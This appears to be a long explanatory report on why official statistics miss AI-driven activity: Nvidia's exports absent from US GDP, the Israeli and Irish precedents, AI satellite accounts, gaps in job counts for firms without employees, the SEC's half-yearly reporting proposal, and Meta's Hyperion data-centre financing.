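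BEA's *Factoryless Goods Producers* (2014) described what the rule would mean for American companies that sell goods without running factories, but said that BEA had "no plans to introduce changes to core U.S. economic accounts". Epoch attributes this to political objections and the difficulty of collecting the data.

BEA expected the rule to leave total GDP unchanged, because changes in consumption and investment would offset any change in net exports. That conflicts with Epoch's example, in which recording Nvidia's sale adds $30,000 to net exports while the data centre's investment stays at $50,000. BEA's reasoning would hold for a firm whose markup already appeared elsewhere in the accounts, as Apple's does, and BEA may have had such firms in mind. It acknowledged at the time that it had too little information to estimate the amounts.

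The political objections were mostly about a related rule on industry codes. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees those codes, had told agencies in 2011 to classify factoryless producers as manufacturers by 2017. Until then, one agency might put such a firm in wholesale trade while another put it somewhere else. The Census Bureau tested questions for identifying these firms in its 2012 economic census, but follow-up interviews showed companies answered them inconsistently. OMB dropped the plan in its *2017 North American Industry Classification System (NAICS) Revision* (2014), citing the failed test and about 22,000 public comments.

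Many opponents feared that the change would make American manufacturing look healthier than it was. *A Step in the Right Direction*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the change would have counted outsourced production as American output and shrunk the reported trade deficit in goods. The institute also thought it could weaken laws that require the government to buy American products. These are reasonable worries about how the figures are used. But changing the industry codes would only have moved output between industries, so dropping that plan did not itself cause the gap in GDP.

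Economists had also described the missing exports before Epoch measured them. VoxEU's *Global value chains and the US missing exports* points out that when American multinationals sell goods made elsewhere, the value of their brands and technology appears in no country's trade statistics. Epoch showed how large the problem had become at one company. It investigated because investment in computers and net imports of computers had risen almost in lockstep, which made the boom appear to add nothing to GDP.

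The 2025 edition of the IMF's manual more explicitly classifies sales such as Nvidia's as exports of goods, even if the company does nothing to the chips before reselling them. The IMF's *SNA and BPM Implementation Plan* (2026) gives 2029–30 as the target for countries to adopt the new standards, and BEA took five years to implement the previous set. Epoch suggests that BEA could instead record the markups as exports of intellectual property, which would avoid the argument over what counts as American manufacturing. But this would depart from the international standard and might take just as long.

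Anyone could follow Nvidia's growth in its own accounts, which it publishes within weeks of each quarter's end and which Epoch used for its estimate. The Nvidia case is therefore a classification gap. There is also a coverage gap, because no American form collects data on chips that change hands abroad, but agencies have little reason to design one until they adopt the rule. Publishing GDP every week would not have helped, because the long delay is in adopting the rule for using the company's figures, which will have taken at least fifteen years if the United States meets the 2029–30 target.

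### What happens when a country does follow the rule

Nvidia bought the Israeli firm Mellanox for $6.9 billion in 2020 and kept its operations as a separate accounting unit. The unit designs networking chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and Israel's statistics bureau counts the sales as "exports that did not cross the country's borders". According to Globes' *Israel's GDP growth reflects fast-rising Nvidia revenue* (2026), these exports were around $2 billion a quarter for years and reached $8 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Nvidia accounts for most of these exports.

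Israel's economy grew by 3.5% in 2025, but by only 2.1% without Nvidia. Economists interviewed by Globes disagreed about which figure to use. Benjamin Bental thinks it makes sense to include Nvidia's contribution as a return on Israeli knowledge, although it is a poor measure of Israeli workers' productivity or quality of life. Jonathan Katz, chief economist at Leader Capital Markets, says the growth is "not really our growth". He adds that it makes the public finances look better, since government debt is about 70% of official GDP but closer to 74% without Nvidia. The statistics bureau now publishes growth both with and without Nvidia's exports.

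### Ireland's 26% growth

Ireland had a much larger version of the same problem a decade earlier. In March 2016 its Central Statistics Office (CSO) estimated that GDP had grown by 7.8% in 2015. On 12 July it raised the figure to 26.3%, as The Irish Times' *Handful of multinationals behind 26.3% growth in GDP* reports. Employment had grown by 2.6%, according to eolas Magazine.

A few multinationals, reportedly including Apple, had moved assets to Ireland, mainly patents and other intellectual property. Aircraft leasing companies also moved planes onto Irish books, and some foreign firms became Irish through mergers. A July statement in the records of the Oireachtas (2016), Ireland's parliament, describes how the patents raised GDP. An Irish company that used to pay royalties to a foreign owner no longer had to, so Ireland's imports fell. And when a company based in Ireland hired a factory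 abroad to make its products, Irish statisticians counted the products as Irish trade, even if they never entered Ireland.

The second effect comes from the ownership rule that the United States did not adopt. If Nvidia moved its chip designs to an Irish subsidiary, which then hired TSMC and sold the chips, Epoch's missing $30,000 would appear in Irish GDP even if no one relocated.

The OECD's *Irish GDP up by 26 per cent in 2015* (2016) explains that national accounts assign a patent to its economic owner, meaning whoever bears the risks and receives the rewards, so moving the legal title alone is not enough to move the patent in the accounts. In the Irish cases, decision-making and control seemed to have moved as well, so the OECD thought Ireland was right to include the value in its GDP. Khder et al. found no similar rise in employment or new physical capital to match the GDP revision,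 and they called for a clearer definition of economic ownership. The test could become harder to apply to an automated firm, because officials would have to decide where an AI system makes its decisions.

The CSO was better placed than most agencies to understand the companies because it already had a Large Cases Unit, whose staff work closely with the biggest multinationals and collect detailed data from them. This unit received the information on the relocations, according to a September statement to the Oireachtas (2016), but possibly not as soon as the assets moved. The March estimate of 7.8% suggests that the data had either not arrived or not yet been included in the accounts. The public learned the size of the effect more than six months after the year ended.

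Officials from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, visited the CSO in August 2016 and verified the results. By then the delay was over, but GDP, though correctly calculated, had become a poor guide to Irish living standards or the government's ability to repay its debts.

In response, CSO's *Economic Statistics Review (ESRG) Report* (2016) recommended that December a modified measure of national income called GNI*. Ordinary gross national income already excludes most of the profit that belongs to foreign owners. GNI* also excludes the profits that relocated companies retain and the depreciation of foreign-owned assets in Ireland, including the declining value of the patents. The report also recommended showing the large multinationals separately from the rest of the economy in parts of the accounts, which lets readers see their combined effect without learning any one company's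 figures.

The CSO has published GNI* since 2017. It reflects what Irish residents earn much better than GDP does, but it cannot show that another company is about to move its patents. The Irish and Israeli remedies work because a handful of large firms cause most of the distortion and statisticians know who they are. These remedies would be much harder to apply to thousands of automated firms that moved their software between countries.

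### Separate accounts for AI

Even with corrected figures for Nvidia's exports, officials would still know little about the AI systems that run on its chips. AI companies sell most of their services to other businesses, so GDP includes these services only as part of the value of what those businesses produce. The spending is also split across industry codes for cloud computing, software and professional services. In *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey propose putting it all in one set of accounts. Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia who also works at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, and McKelvey works at the Bank of Canada.

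One way to measure spending on AI computing is to take the electricity that American data centres use, estimate how many hours of chip time it could power, and value those hours at rental prices. By this method, spending rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. Computing capacity grew faster, roughly tripling each year, because newer chips do more work for the money.

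Korinek and McKelvey's most striking figures adjust for quality. The price of a fixed amount of text from a model of given ability fell by about 97% a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as much each year. Models' answers also became 2.2 times longer each year, so they reduce the gain to about 16-fold. Multiplying that by the rise in spending, about 2.4-fold a year, gives 39 times as much AI output for users each year. The training of new models grew more slowly, nearly ninefold a year by their measure. Combining output for users with training, they estimate that AI production grew by more than 2,200% in both 2024 and 2025.

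They then imagine that all AI systems and data centres are on one island with its own GDP. The island sells AI services to people, invests in new models, and imports electricity and human labour.

| Component of "AI GDP" in 2025 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| AI services | +164.4 |
| Computing for training and research | +109.6 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Labour to build and run AI services | −11.0 |
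| Data-centre labour | −0.4 |
| Total | 250.7 |

At current prices, the island's output was about equal to the revenue of American passenger airlines. Measuring the island's GDP would not solve the Nvidia problem, because the island also imports its chips, so that figure excludes their value.

Some of the inputs are rough. Korinek and McKelvey assume that companies split their computing about equally between training models and serving users, because there is very little data on the actual split. They also know little about AI companies' profit margins.

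Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) raises a more basic objection to the quality-adjusted figures. GDP measures market transactions, which depend on both what buyers want and what producers can make. If a model becomes 16 times cheaper to use, its users don't necessarily get 16 times the benefit, because extra speed and ability may be worth less and less to them. Statisticians already adjust computer prices for quality, but this doesn't show how much buyers value each improvement.

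At 2023 prices, Korinek and McKelvey's AI GDP for 2025 comes to about $31 trillion, roughly the size of the whole American economy. Nobody would have bought that much AI at those prices, so the figure makes sense as an index of growing capacity but not as a sum of money to compare with GDP. Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between test scores and economic value is uncertain, and they don't claim that AI is distorting headline GDP much today.

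Korinek and McKelvey's case is mainly about the future. Better computer chips in earlier decades made workers more productive, so the gains depended on what people did with them. AI might replace workers instead, and capacity that hardly registers today could then quickly turn into output. A finance ministry that looked only at current revenue might be unprepared for a fall in income and payroll taxes. They note that the last comparable reform, which began counting research and development as investment, took decades to go from proposal to implementation.

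The spending and capacity figures are the most useful part of the proposal, since nobody has to judge how much a better answer is worth to compile them. Officials could see from them that something was growing fast, but not which companies were using it, and an automated haulage company would still be counted as haulage.

Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes an index of AI use that might give a more accurate picture. AI providers already meter how much text their models process for each customer, and they could report totals by industry and region without naming customers. A sudden rise in one industry could show up long before the next annual survey. But the index would miss a firm that ran a freely downloadable model on its own machines, and some automated firms would have good commercial reasons to do that.

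### What BEA has tried

BEA's standard way to track an activity that cuts across industries is to build a satellite account, which rearranges the ordinary data around a subject such as tourism or the marine economy without changing GDP. It built one for the digital economy, which it estimated at 10% of GDP in 2022.

*Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, by three BEA economists (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026), considers doing the same for AI and explains the obstacles. The BEA's product tables have no category that covers only AI, though they are detailed enough to list three kinds of circular saw blade for woodworking separately. AI chips are grouped with other chips, and AI software with other software. In 2019 a government survey asked companies about their research spending on AI, and 2,590 reported some, but later surveys have not asked consistently.

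BEA's *Digital Economy* lists the agency's work on AI from November 2024 to July 2026. Most of the items are papers, including early estimates of AI's effect on costs and prices by industry. The list does not include an AI satellite account. BEA's *Research Spotlights* describes another paper, on how GDP might include AI services that people use for free. BEA's director, Arora (2026), has recommended tracing AI through the accounts that BEA produces with BLS, which divide each industry's output among labour, equipment, energy and other inputs.

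BEA has also improved its figures on international supply chains, and since May 2026 it has published the domestic and foreign sources of value throughout the American economy (BEA 2026). Such statistics should show the American design work inside an imported server, but Epoch notes that they currently rely on the same trade records that miss Nvidia's sales, so they miss this work too.

The 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts, the international standard for GDP, treats AI systems as a type of computer software and recommends that countries show them as a separate item within that category. This would make investment in AI easier to see, but it would not identify firms run by AI.

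For now, Highfill and colleagues suggest using data from private vendors or the annual reports of companies such as Nvidia. They write that adding AI questions to the government's own surveys "would take many years".

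## US job counts and business surveys

Nvidia's chip sales are missing from GDP, but the official job count includes its American staff because they are on its payroll. An automated firm might have no payroll. BLS would correctly count no jobs there, but the firm would also be missing from most of the surveys and tax records that American agencies use to find businesses.

### How BLS counts jobs

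The monthly payroll survey covers about 622,000 worksites, according to American Action Forum's *Revisions Published With (Thankfully) Little Fanfare* (2026). Those worksites hold about a quarter of the country's payroll jobs, and in most states they are free not to reply. Federal Reserve economist Decker (2026), in *Measuring Payroll Employment*, explains how BLS turns the replies into an estimate for each narrow industry:

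this month's jobs = last month's jobs × growth at worksites that reported in both months + forecast for new and closed firms

BLS needs the forecast because new worksites can't enter the sample until at least a year after they hire their first employee. Closures are also hard to detect because many businesses that don't answer the survey are still operating.

BLS assumes that worksites that did not reply grew at the same rate as those that did. Jobs at closed firms therefore stay in the estimate and stand in for jobs at new firms. Suppose an industry has 1,000 jobs. Worksites with 30 jobs close, new ones open with 35, and nothing changes at the rest. The true total is now 1,005, but the survey alone gives 1,000. BLS has to estimate the other five with a statistical model called the birth-death model.

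The birth-death model extends patterns from about five years of tax records. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Birth-Death Model Frequently Asked Questions* says those records lag by six to nine months, and warns of large errors when a pandemic or hurricane breaks the usual pattern. Since February 2026, the model has also used the current month's survey replies.

In the year to March 2025, the model's forecasts accounted for more than 70% of the private-sector job growth that BLS first published. If AI led start-ups to hire far fewer people than they used to, the model might keep adding too many jobs until the tax records became available.

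Each February, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) replaces its survey estimate of jobs for the previous March with a count based mainly on state unemployment-insurance records. The difference is called the benchmark revision. Employers report their staff and wages to the state agencies every quarter, and these records cover about 97% of jobs, according to *BLS Establishment Survey National Estimates Revised to Incorporate March 2024 Benchmarks* (2025). BLS then spreads the correction evenly over the preceding 11 months, so if the survey had missed a sudden wave of layoffs, the corrected figures would show a gradual decline instead. This method assumes that the error builds up steadily, which Robertson, a BLS researcher whom Decker quotes, considers "almost certainly wrong".

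Even so, few economic surveys get such a thorough check so soon. By February 2026, BLS had corrected its job figures up to March 2025, while the monthly retail and manufacturing surveys that feed into GDP had incorporated annual data only up to 2022.

### The 911,000-job revision

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025), released that September, estimated that the US had 911,000 (0.6%) fewer jobs in March 2025 than the survey suggested. The bureau's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) reported a final downward revision of 862,000 jobs, or 0.5%, compared with an average revision of 0.2% over the previous ten years. The final revision was the largest since 2009.

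The final revision was 898,000 after seasonal adjustment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), published on 11 February, also cut estimated job growth during 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, or about 15,000 a month. Outside analysts had some warning, because BLS publishes the tax-based counts every quarter and anyone can compare them with the survey.

Analysts disagreed about the cause. RSM's *BLS revisions show 911,000 fewer jobs created than estimated* pointed to the birth-death model's known difficulty with falling business formation and bankruptcies. BLS's early research instead pointed to the survey. Some businesses had reported more staff to the survey than to the unemployment-insurance system, and businesses that did not respond to the survey had reported less employment to that system than those that did.

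Decker's later breakdown supports BLS. The model caused only 14% of the revision to private-sector jobs, and survey errors caused nearly all the rest. In the large revisions of 2009, 2010 and 2012, the model caused an average of 82%.

The 14% figure understates the model's error because BLS had already corrected some of the model's forecasts in February 2025, removing about 200,000 jobs of error. Without that correction, the total revision would have exceeded a million jobs, and the model's share would have been roughly 30%, with most of the error still coming from the survey.

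The latest revision is much smaller. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026), released on 28 August, estimated that the survey had overstated the number of jobs in March 2026 by 79,000, or 0.1%. Private employers had 178,000 fewer jobs than BLS had estimated, and governments had 99,000 more. BLS will not change its official figures until it publishes the final revision in February 2027.

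Some errors in individual industries were larger but cancelled out. BLS had counted about 155,000 too many jobs in retail and 135,000 too few in transport and warehousing. In the information industry, which includes software publishing and data processing, it had counted 87,000 too few, an error of 3%. Anyone looking for AI's effects in a particular industry therefore has to allow for a much larger error than in the national total.

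### Companies with no employees

Unemployment-insurance tax records eventually fill the gaps that delay leaves in the job figures, but they don't cover companies without employees. The tax is charged on wages, so a company that pays none owes nothing and files no staff numbers. BLS also draws its survey sample from these records, so the benchmark revision, which compares the survey with the records, can't reveal the missing companies.

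If the company paid its founder a salary, it would usually become an employer with one job. BLS would count that job correctly, but the company would still look tiny in the job counts, however large its sales were.

The absence of automated firms from job counts matters when officials use jobs as a guide to business activity. If an automated freight broker took all the customers of ten ordinary brokers, BLS would record the layoffs at the ten firms, but its job figures would not show that another company was doing the work. The industry could appear to be shrinking while it handled more freight than before.

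The earliest federal record would probably be an application for an employer identification number, which corporations need for tax purposes even if they have no employees. The Census Bureau counts these applications in its Business Formation Statistics and publishes the totals within weeks. An application shows that somebody has set up a business or plans to, but not whether the business has sold anything.

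The table below follows a company that starts trading in January 2026 and never hires anyone.

| Source | When the company would first appear | What officials could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Business applications | Within weeks | That a new business may exist |
| Payroll survey and unemployment-insurance records | Never | Nothing |
| Census Bureau's fortnightly business survey | Never | Nothing |
| Corporate tax return for 2026 | April 2027, or October 2027 with an extension | Its income and costs, under tax confidentiality |
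| Annual statistics on firms without employees | Around 2028 | Its sales, as part of an industry total |
| Tax tabulations used to revise GDP | September 2029, if BEA keeps to its 2026 timetable | Its income, as part of a national total |

The annual statistics on firms without employees cover roughly 30 million businesses, most of them self-employed people with modest sales. Census Bureau staff compile the figures from tax records and check which firms really have no employees. A company with a billion dollars in sales and no payroll might look like an error, which could prompt somebody to investigate, but the information would be about two years old by then.

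A company that hired even one person would appear in government records earlier. Employers generally have up to 20 days to report a new hire to their state, which passes the record to a national directory used mainly to collect child support. Decker suggests that BLS could use the directory to find new businesses soon after they first hire. The directory would include an automated firm whose only employee was a caretaker, but it would not show that the firm was large.

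### The Census Bureau's AI questions

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which runs every two weeks, also covers only employers. It samples about 1.2 million businesses in panels of about 200,000, according to Goldschlag in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*. Only 10% to 15% reply, so each round produces roughly 20,000 to 30,000 responses. The bureau publishes results less than a month after collecting the responses.

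According to Goldschlag's figures, the wider wording of the survey question in November 2025 raised the reported share of firms using AI by about seven percentage points, roughly as much as the share rose over the next 11 months. Comparing a figure from just before the change with the latest one would therefore make the growth in AI use look about twice as large as it was.

The bureau occasionally adds more detailed questions. In late 2025 and early 2026, it asked firms which functions they used AI in, from a list that included finance, sales and management. Goldschlag reports that 44% of AI-using firms used it to help workers with their tasks, 10% used it to replace tasks, and 11% had created new tasks. Of the firms that replaced tasks, 71% said only a small number were affected.

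These questions come closer to identifying an automated firm than a simple question about AI use, but a company that ticked every function might be run by AI or might just have one chatbot user in each department. It would be better to ask which decisions the company lets AI make without a person's approval. The public would still see only totals, and confidentiality rules already remove about 28% of the survey's state-level figures.

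The bureau's larger surveys are much slower. Its Annual Business Survey covers between 300,000 and 850,000 firms but doesn't include questions about AI every year. The 2023 edition covered AI use from 2020 to 2022, and the bureau published the results in autumn 2024. Some of them described a period before ChatGPT existed. Another annual survey is due to collect data on how much firms spent on AI in 2025, but by mid-2026 the bureau had published that survey's results only up to 2023.

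### When industry codes change

OMB revises the list of industry codes every five years, most recently in 2022, and the next edition is due in 2027. Agencies then need time to adopt each edition. The payroll survey began classifying shops and online retailers differently in 2023, according to GAO's *Federal Statistics* (2026), a review by Congress's audit agency. A type of business that became common just after an edition came out could wait more than five years for its own code.

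Individual firms can also have the wrong industry code for years. In its March 2024 benchmark, BLS moved about 50,000 jobs from computer manufacturing to the category for company head offices and revised the affected figures back to 2005. In 2018, it moved 336,000 jobs out of the category for wholesale agents and brokers, revising most of the affected series back to 1990.

These classification errors barely affect the national job total, but they matter to anyone trying to tell whether AI is changing a particular industry. An automated firm could create them more often than an ordinary company because it could change its line of business without retraining staff or moving premises. It could then keep its old industry code until BLS's next yearly update. A firm without employees chooses its own business code on its tax return, so an outdated code might go unnoticed for longer.

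### Fewer replies and faster surveys

Fewer people and businesses now answer the surveys behind US job counts. GAO found that the payroll survey's response rate fell from 62% to 42% between 2015 and 2025. Over the same period, the rate for the household survey, which produces the unemployment rate, fell from 87% to 69%. The Atlanta Fed's *More Than Missing Data* (2026) reports that the household survey's response rate had already dropped from 90% in 2013 to 82% just before the pandemic. It was 64% in November 2025, immediately after the government shutdown. The payroll survey's decline has levelled off, according to Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?*

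Smaller samples provide less detail. Between 2020 and 2025, BLS cut the number of monthly payroll series it aims to publish from 25,450 to 22,900, and it no longer reports jobs in breakfast cereal manufacturing. The household survey has too few respondents to track young programmers separately. This detail matters because Carollo and colleagues see some evidence that AI is affecting early-career workers and a few narrow occupations.

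Money and outside advice are also scarcer. The Labor and Commerce departments abolished three committees of experts and data users in 2025. BLS officials told GAO that the agency had no plan to replace the lost advice, partly because of limited resources. Funding constraints may also delay an online version of the household survey, planned for 2027.

The job figures are still useful. Twelve of the 14 specialists GAO interviewed considered them accurate enough for economic policy and business decisions, and the other two did not disagree. Decker calculates that revisions to private employment have averaged 0.3% since 2004, less than half the average revision to GDP.

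Agencies have also shown they can move quickly. In spring 2020 the Census Bureau launched weekly surveys of households and small businesses within weeks of the first lockdowns. The small-business survey was the forerunner of today's fortnightly survey. BLS changed its birth-death model to account for unusual numbers of businesses reporting no remaining staff. Federal Reserve economists used records from a large payroll company to track employment weekly.

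Australia went further by using tax records. Its statistics bureau published weekly job figures from January 2020 to March 2025, based on data employers sent to the tax office when they paid staff. It then stopped the weekly series so it could use the same data in its main monthly earnings figures.

The pandemic examples suggest that agencies could shorten delays considerably if governments gave them data and money. But the new sources all relied on employers, payrolls or households, so they would also miss a company without employees.

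### Proposals and reporting rules

In a 2026 paper, Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, makes eleven proposals for measuring AI's effects. He thinks most of the necessary infrastructure already exists. Under his proposals, the Census Bureau would ask its detailed AI questions every year, and BLS would ask employers how many people they had hired or laid off because of AI. Agencies would add occupations to quarterly employment records, compare jobs at firms that use AI with jobs at other firms, and use the new-hires directory to update the records sooner. Other proposals cover household surveys, graduates' careers and researchers' access to detailed data.

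Most of these proposals would help officials understand how AI affects workers, which is Goldschlag's main aim, but two could also help find automated firms. One would expand an experimental method that searches the text of business applications for AI start-ups. It could flag a new company within weeks if the founder mentioned AI on the form. The other would have AI developers share their business customers' details with statistical agencies, which would match them to government records. Goldschlag would model this matching on an existing programme that links patents to employers, so the agencies would need to add tax records to cover firms without employees.

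Decker suggests finding new businesses through card transactions that identify the seller, which could show when a business opens or closes. The proposal is meant to improve the birth-death model, but it would work equally well for a company with no staff. It would miss companies that sell mainly to other businesses and take payment by bank transfer.

Lawmakers have focused on jobs. Goldschlag describes two bills in Congress that would combine the government's work on measuring AI in an AI Workforce Research Hub, which the Trump administration's AI plan also calls for. A bipartisan group of senators has asked statistical agencies to count the hires, vacancies and layoffs that result from AI. In November 2025, senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a separate bill that would require large companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department.

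Some states already require more information. Washington makes employers report their workers' occupations to the unemployment-insurance system. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies that give notice of mass layoffs whether automation was a cause. Such rules could reveal that an existing company was replacing its staff with AI, but a company automated from the start would have no layoffs to report.

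## Company filings, data-centre finance and the First Brands collapse

A company with no employees does not appear in payroll records, but it still has to publish accounts if its shares trade on an American exchange. These accounts describe a single named company in more detail than a statistical agency could legally publish, and they might be the best public record of a large automated firm. In 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies publish them half as often.

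### What a listed company has to file

A company's annual report, Form 10-K, contains audited accounts and a description of the business and its risks. Three times a year the company files a shorter report, Form 10-Q. According to the SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), the 10-Q includes a full set of financial statements with notes, management's discussion of the results, legal proceedings and any important changes in the company's risks. An independent accountant reviews the quarterly statements for anything that clearly needs correcting, but does not audit them or give an opinion on whether they are fair.

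A company generally has four business days to file a Form 8-K after it goes bankrupt, completes a large acquisition, takes on a major debt, changes its auditor or loses its chief executive. Fast growth does not require a filing, so a company whose sales tripled in a month would normally have no duty to announce this before its next regular report. An internal SEC review concluded in 1969 that a regular quarterly report would be more useful than irregular reports on events, and the agency introduced the 10-Q a year later.

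A private company files none of these forms. It comes under the reporting rules if it lists its shares, sells securities in a registered public offering, or has more than $10 million in assets and at least 2,000 shareholders, or 500 who are not wealthy or professional investors. A private company that raises money from investors usually files a short notice of how much it wants to raise and who runs it. Its lenders and large shareholders often see full accounts, but must keep them confidential under contract. Earlier or more frequent reporting would not close this gap, because the reporting rules do not cover these companies.

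### The proposal for half-yearly accounts

The SEC required quarterly sales figures from 1946 to 1953, half-yearly reports from 1955 and quarterly reports from 1970. The half-yearly reports of the 1950s and 1960s listed only a few items, such as sales, tax and net income, and did not have to include a detailed balance sheet, so they provide little evidence of how full half-yearly accounts would work now.

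Under the SEC's proposal of 5 May 2026, a company could file one half-yearly report, Form 10-S, instead of three quarterly ones. It would choose by ticking a box once a year and could not switch mid-year, according to Fenwick's *SEC Proposal Would Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting on New Form 10-S* (2026). A company that left the box blank would stay on quarterly reports. Goodwin's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026) explains that the new report would be due 40 or 45 days after the half-year ends, the same deadlines as now, and that an accountant would still review it.

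The table shows the longest possible delay between an event and its appearance in a large company's accounts, if the company files on the last permitted day.

| When the event happens | Quarterly reports | Half-yearly reports |
|---|---|---|
| First day of a period that ends with an interim report | About 130 days | About 220 days |
| First day of a period that ends with the annual report | About 150 days | About 245 days |
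| Last day of a period that ends with an interim report | 40 days | 40 days |

The extra three months would matter little for most companies, but much more for one growing very fast. If a firm's sales doubled every 90 days and it always filed 40 days after the period ended, its sales rate on the day its quarterly accounts came out would be 1.9 times the reported average. Just before the next set came out, it would be 3.8 times that average. With half-yearly accounts, the multiples would be 2.5 and about 10.

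Balance sheets are fresher than the sales figures because they show what a company owns and owes on the last day of the period, but a company can make its finances look better for that one day. The examiner in Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy found that the bank had moved about $50 billion of assets off its balance sheet at the end of its second quarter of 2008 through short-term deals that it soon reversed. With fewer reporting dates, companies would have to look sound on fewer days.

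The SEC argues that quarterly reports are a burden, especially for younger companies, and that reducing it might encourage more companies to go public or stay public. Commissioner Hester Peirce, quoted in FindKnowDo's *SEC Proposes to Allow Semiannual Reporting for Registered Issuers*, says the change could "potentially make the public markets more attractive to companies". The argument has merit, because the public gains when a company that would otherwise have stayed private and published no accounts publishes them half-yearly. However, readers could get accounts less often from companies that would have been public anyway. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how many companies would list because of it, and quarterly reports are only one of the burdens of being listed.

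Cohn (2026), in *Investors oppose semiannual reporting, says poll*, describes a survey in which most investors preferred quarterly reports to semiannual ones. Almazora (2026), in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*, reports that the Investment Adviser Association, the CFP Board and the CFA Institute, which represent or certify financial professionals, warn of wider information gaps and higher costs for advisers and their clients. Contributors to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2026) expect many companies that switch to keep releasing important figures every quarter, at least at first. That would limit the delay, but companies could choose which figures to release, and no accountant would have to review them. Persson (2026), in *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back*, worries that giving companies more options would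 make reporting less standardised.

The comment period closed on 6 July. In August, *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), by the campaign group Keep It Quarterly, reported more than 200,000 comments, 99% of them opposed. People who answer a campaign's appeal are not a representative sample, and the SEC's chairman thought the letters reflected a misunderstanding of the plan. The rule was still a proposal then, though the group expected the SEC to go ahead with it.

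Britain made listed companies publish quarterly statements from 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014. In a study for the CFA Institute's research foundation, Robert Pozen, Suresh Nallareddy and Shivaram Rajgopal found that neither change had much effect on how much companies invested. By the end of 2015 fewer than one company in ten had stopped publishing quarterly, and those that stopped lost some analyst coverage. The British statements could be brief and mostly narrative, so they are only loosely comparable to a full 10-Q. Older American evidence gives the SEC's plan more support. Arthur Kraft, Rahul Vashishtha and Mohan Venkatachalam found that companies that moved to more frequent reports between 1950 and 1970 went on to invest less, perhaps because managers worried more about the next set of results.

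If American companies behaved like British ones, most would keep reporting much as before. The companies that stopped would be the concern, because those growing or borrowing unusually fast might want less scrutiny.

### Who owns Hyperion

Even prompt reports can be hard to interpret. The financing of AI data centres is a good example, because the sums are very large and the companies involved publish detailed accounts every quarter.

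In the September draft of *Financing the AI Buildout*, Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), a finance professor at Columbia Business School, projects that American investment in AI data centres will total about $10.3 trillion over 2025–2032, or 3.6% of GDP a year. That would be a larger share of the economy than the railways, electrification or the interstate highways took. The projection is based on planned projects, many of which companies may delay or cancel. Figures for recent spending are more certain. Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet together invested about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. Forecasts for 2026 exceed $800 billion, which would be more than the cash their operations bring in for the first time.

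The companies therefore need outside funding, and much of it comes through special-purpose vehicles. These are separate legal entities that a company sets up to own assets or carry debt, often off its own balance sheet. Meta used one for Hyperion, a vast data-centre campus in Louisiana.

A joint venture owns the campus. Meta (2025) announced in October that funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl hold 80% of the venture and Meta holds 20%. They agreed to split construction costs in the same proportions, with the buildings and the power, cooling and network equipment costing about $27 billion in total. Meta put in land and half-built structures, Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion.

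Most of the money is borrowed, though not by Meta. A holding company on Blue Owl's side, Beignet Investor, issued $27.3 billion of bonds to PIMCO and other investors, according to Wallstreetcn's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated!* (2026), which summarises American press reports. In his March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh instead calls the joint venture Beignet and treats it as the borrower. The difference hardly affects the risk to Meta, but it suggests that even a specialist can find the structure difficult to follow.

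Meta is the only tenant, with four-year leases that begin in 2029 and can be renewed for up to 20 years in total. Lenders would not normally advance $27 billion for two decades against a four-year lease, so Meta also gave a residual value guarantee. If Meta leaves early and certain other conditions are met, it must pay the difference if the campus is then worth less than a guaranteed amount. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reported in September, weeks before the announcement, that this guarantee had set off a bidding war among lenders.

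### What appears in Meta's accounts

In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) put its maximum possible loss on the venture at $45.99 billion, while the balance sheet shows $2.37 billion.

| Meta's commitment to Hyperion, 31 March 2026 | Billions of dollars | Where a reader finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Its 20% stake | 2.37 | Balance sheet, within a larger total |
| First four years of rent, from 2029 | 12.31 | Notes |
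| Guarantee of the campus's value | About 28 | Notes |
| Construction costs still to pay | About 3.3, by subtraction | Notes, within the total |
| Greatest possible loss | 45.99 | Notes |

Meta is unlikely ever to owe the greatest possible loss, which counts every item in full, because the guaranteed amount falls over time.

Under American accounting rules, the rest stays off Meta's balance sheet for two reasons. Meta records a liability for the guarantee only if it thinks a payment is probable, which it does not. It would have to include the venture's assets and debts only if it had the power to direct the activities that matter most to the venture's economic performance. Meta concluded that it lacks this power, although it manages the construction and the property and will be the only occupant. It judged that the decisions that matter most are about finding new tenants and selling the buildings,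 and that it does not control them.

Meta's auditor, Ernst & Young, accepted that conclusion but named it a critical audit matter, the label for an especially difficult judgement that an auditor has to describe in its opinion. According to Wallstreetcn, Ernst & Young called the question "particularly challenging", and four Democratic senators asked the government's Financial Stability Oversight Council to look into such deals.

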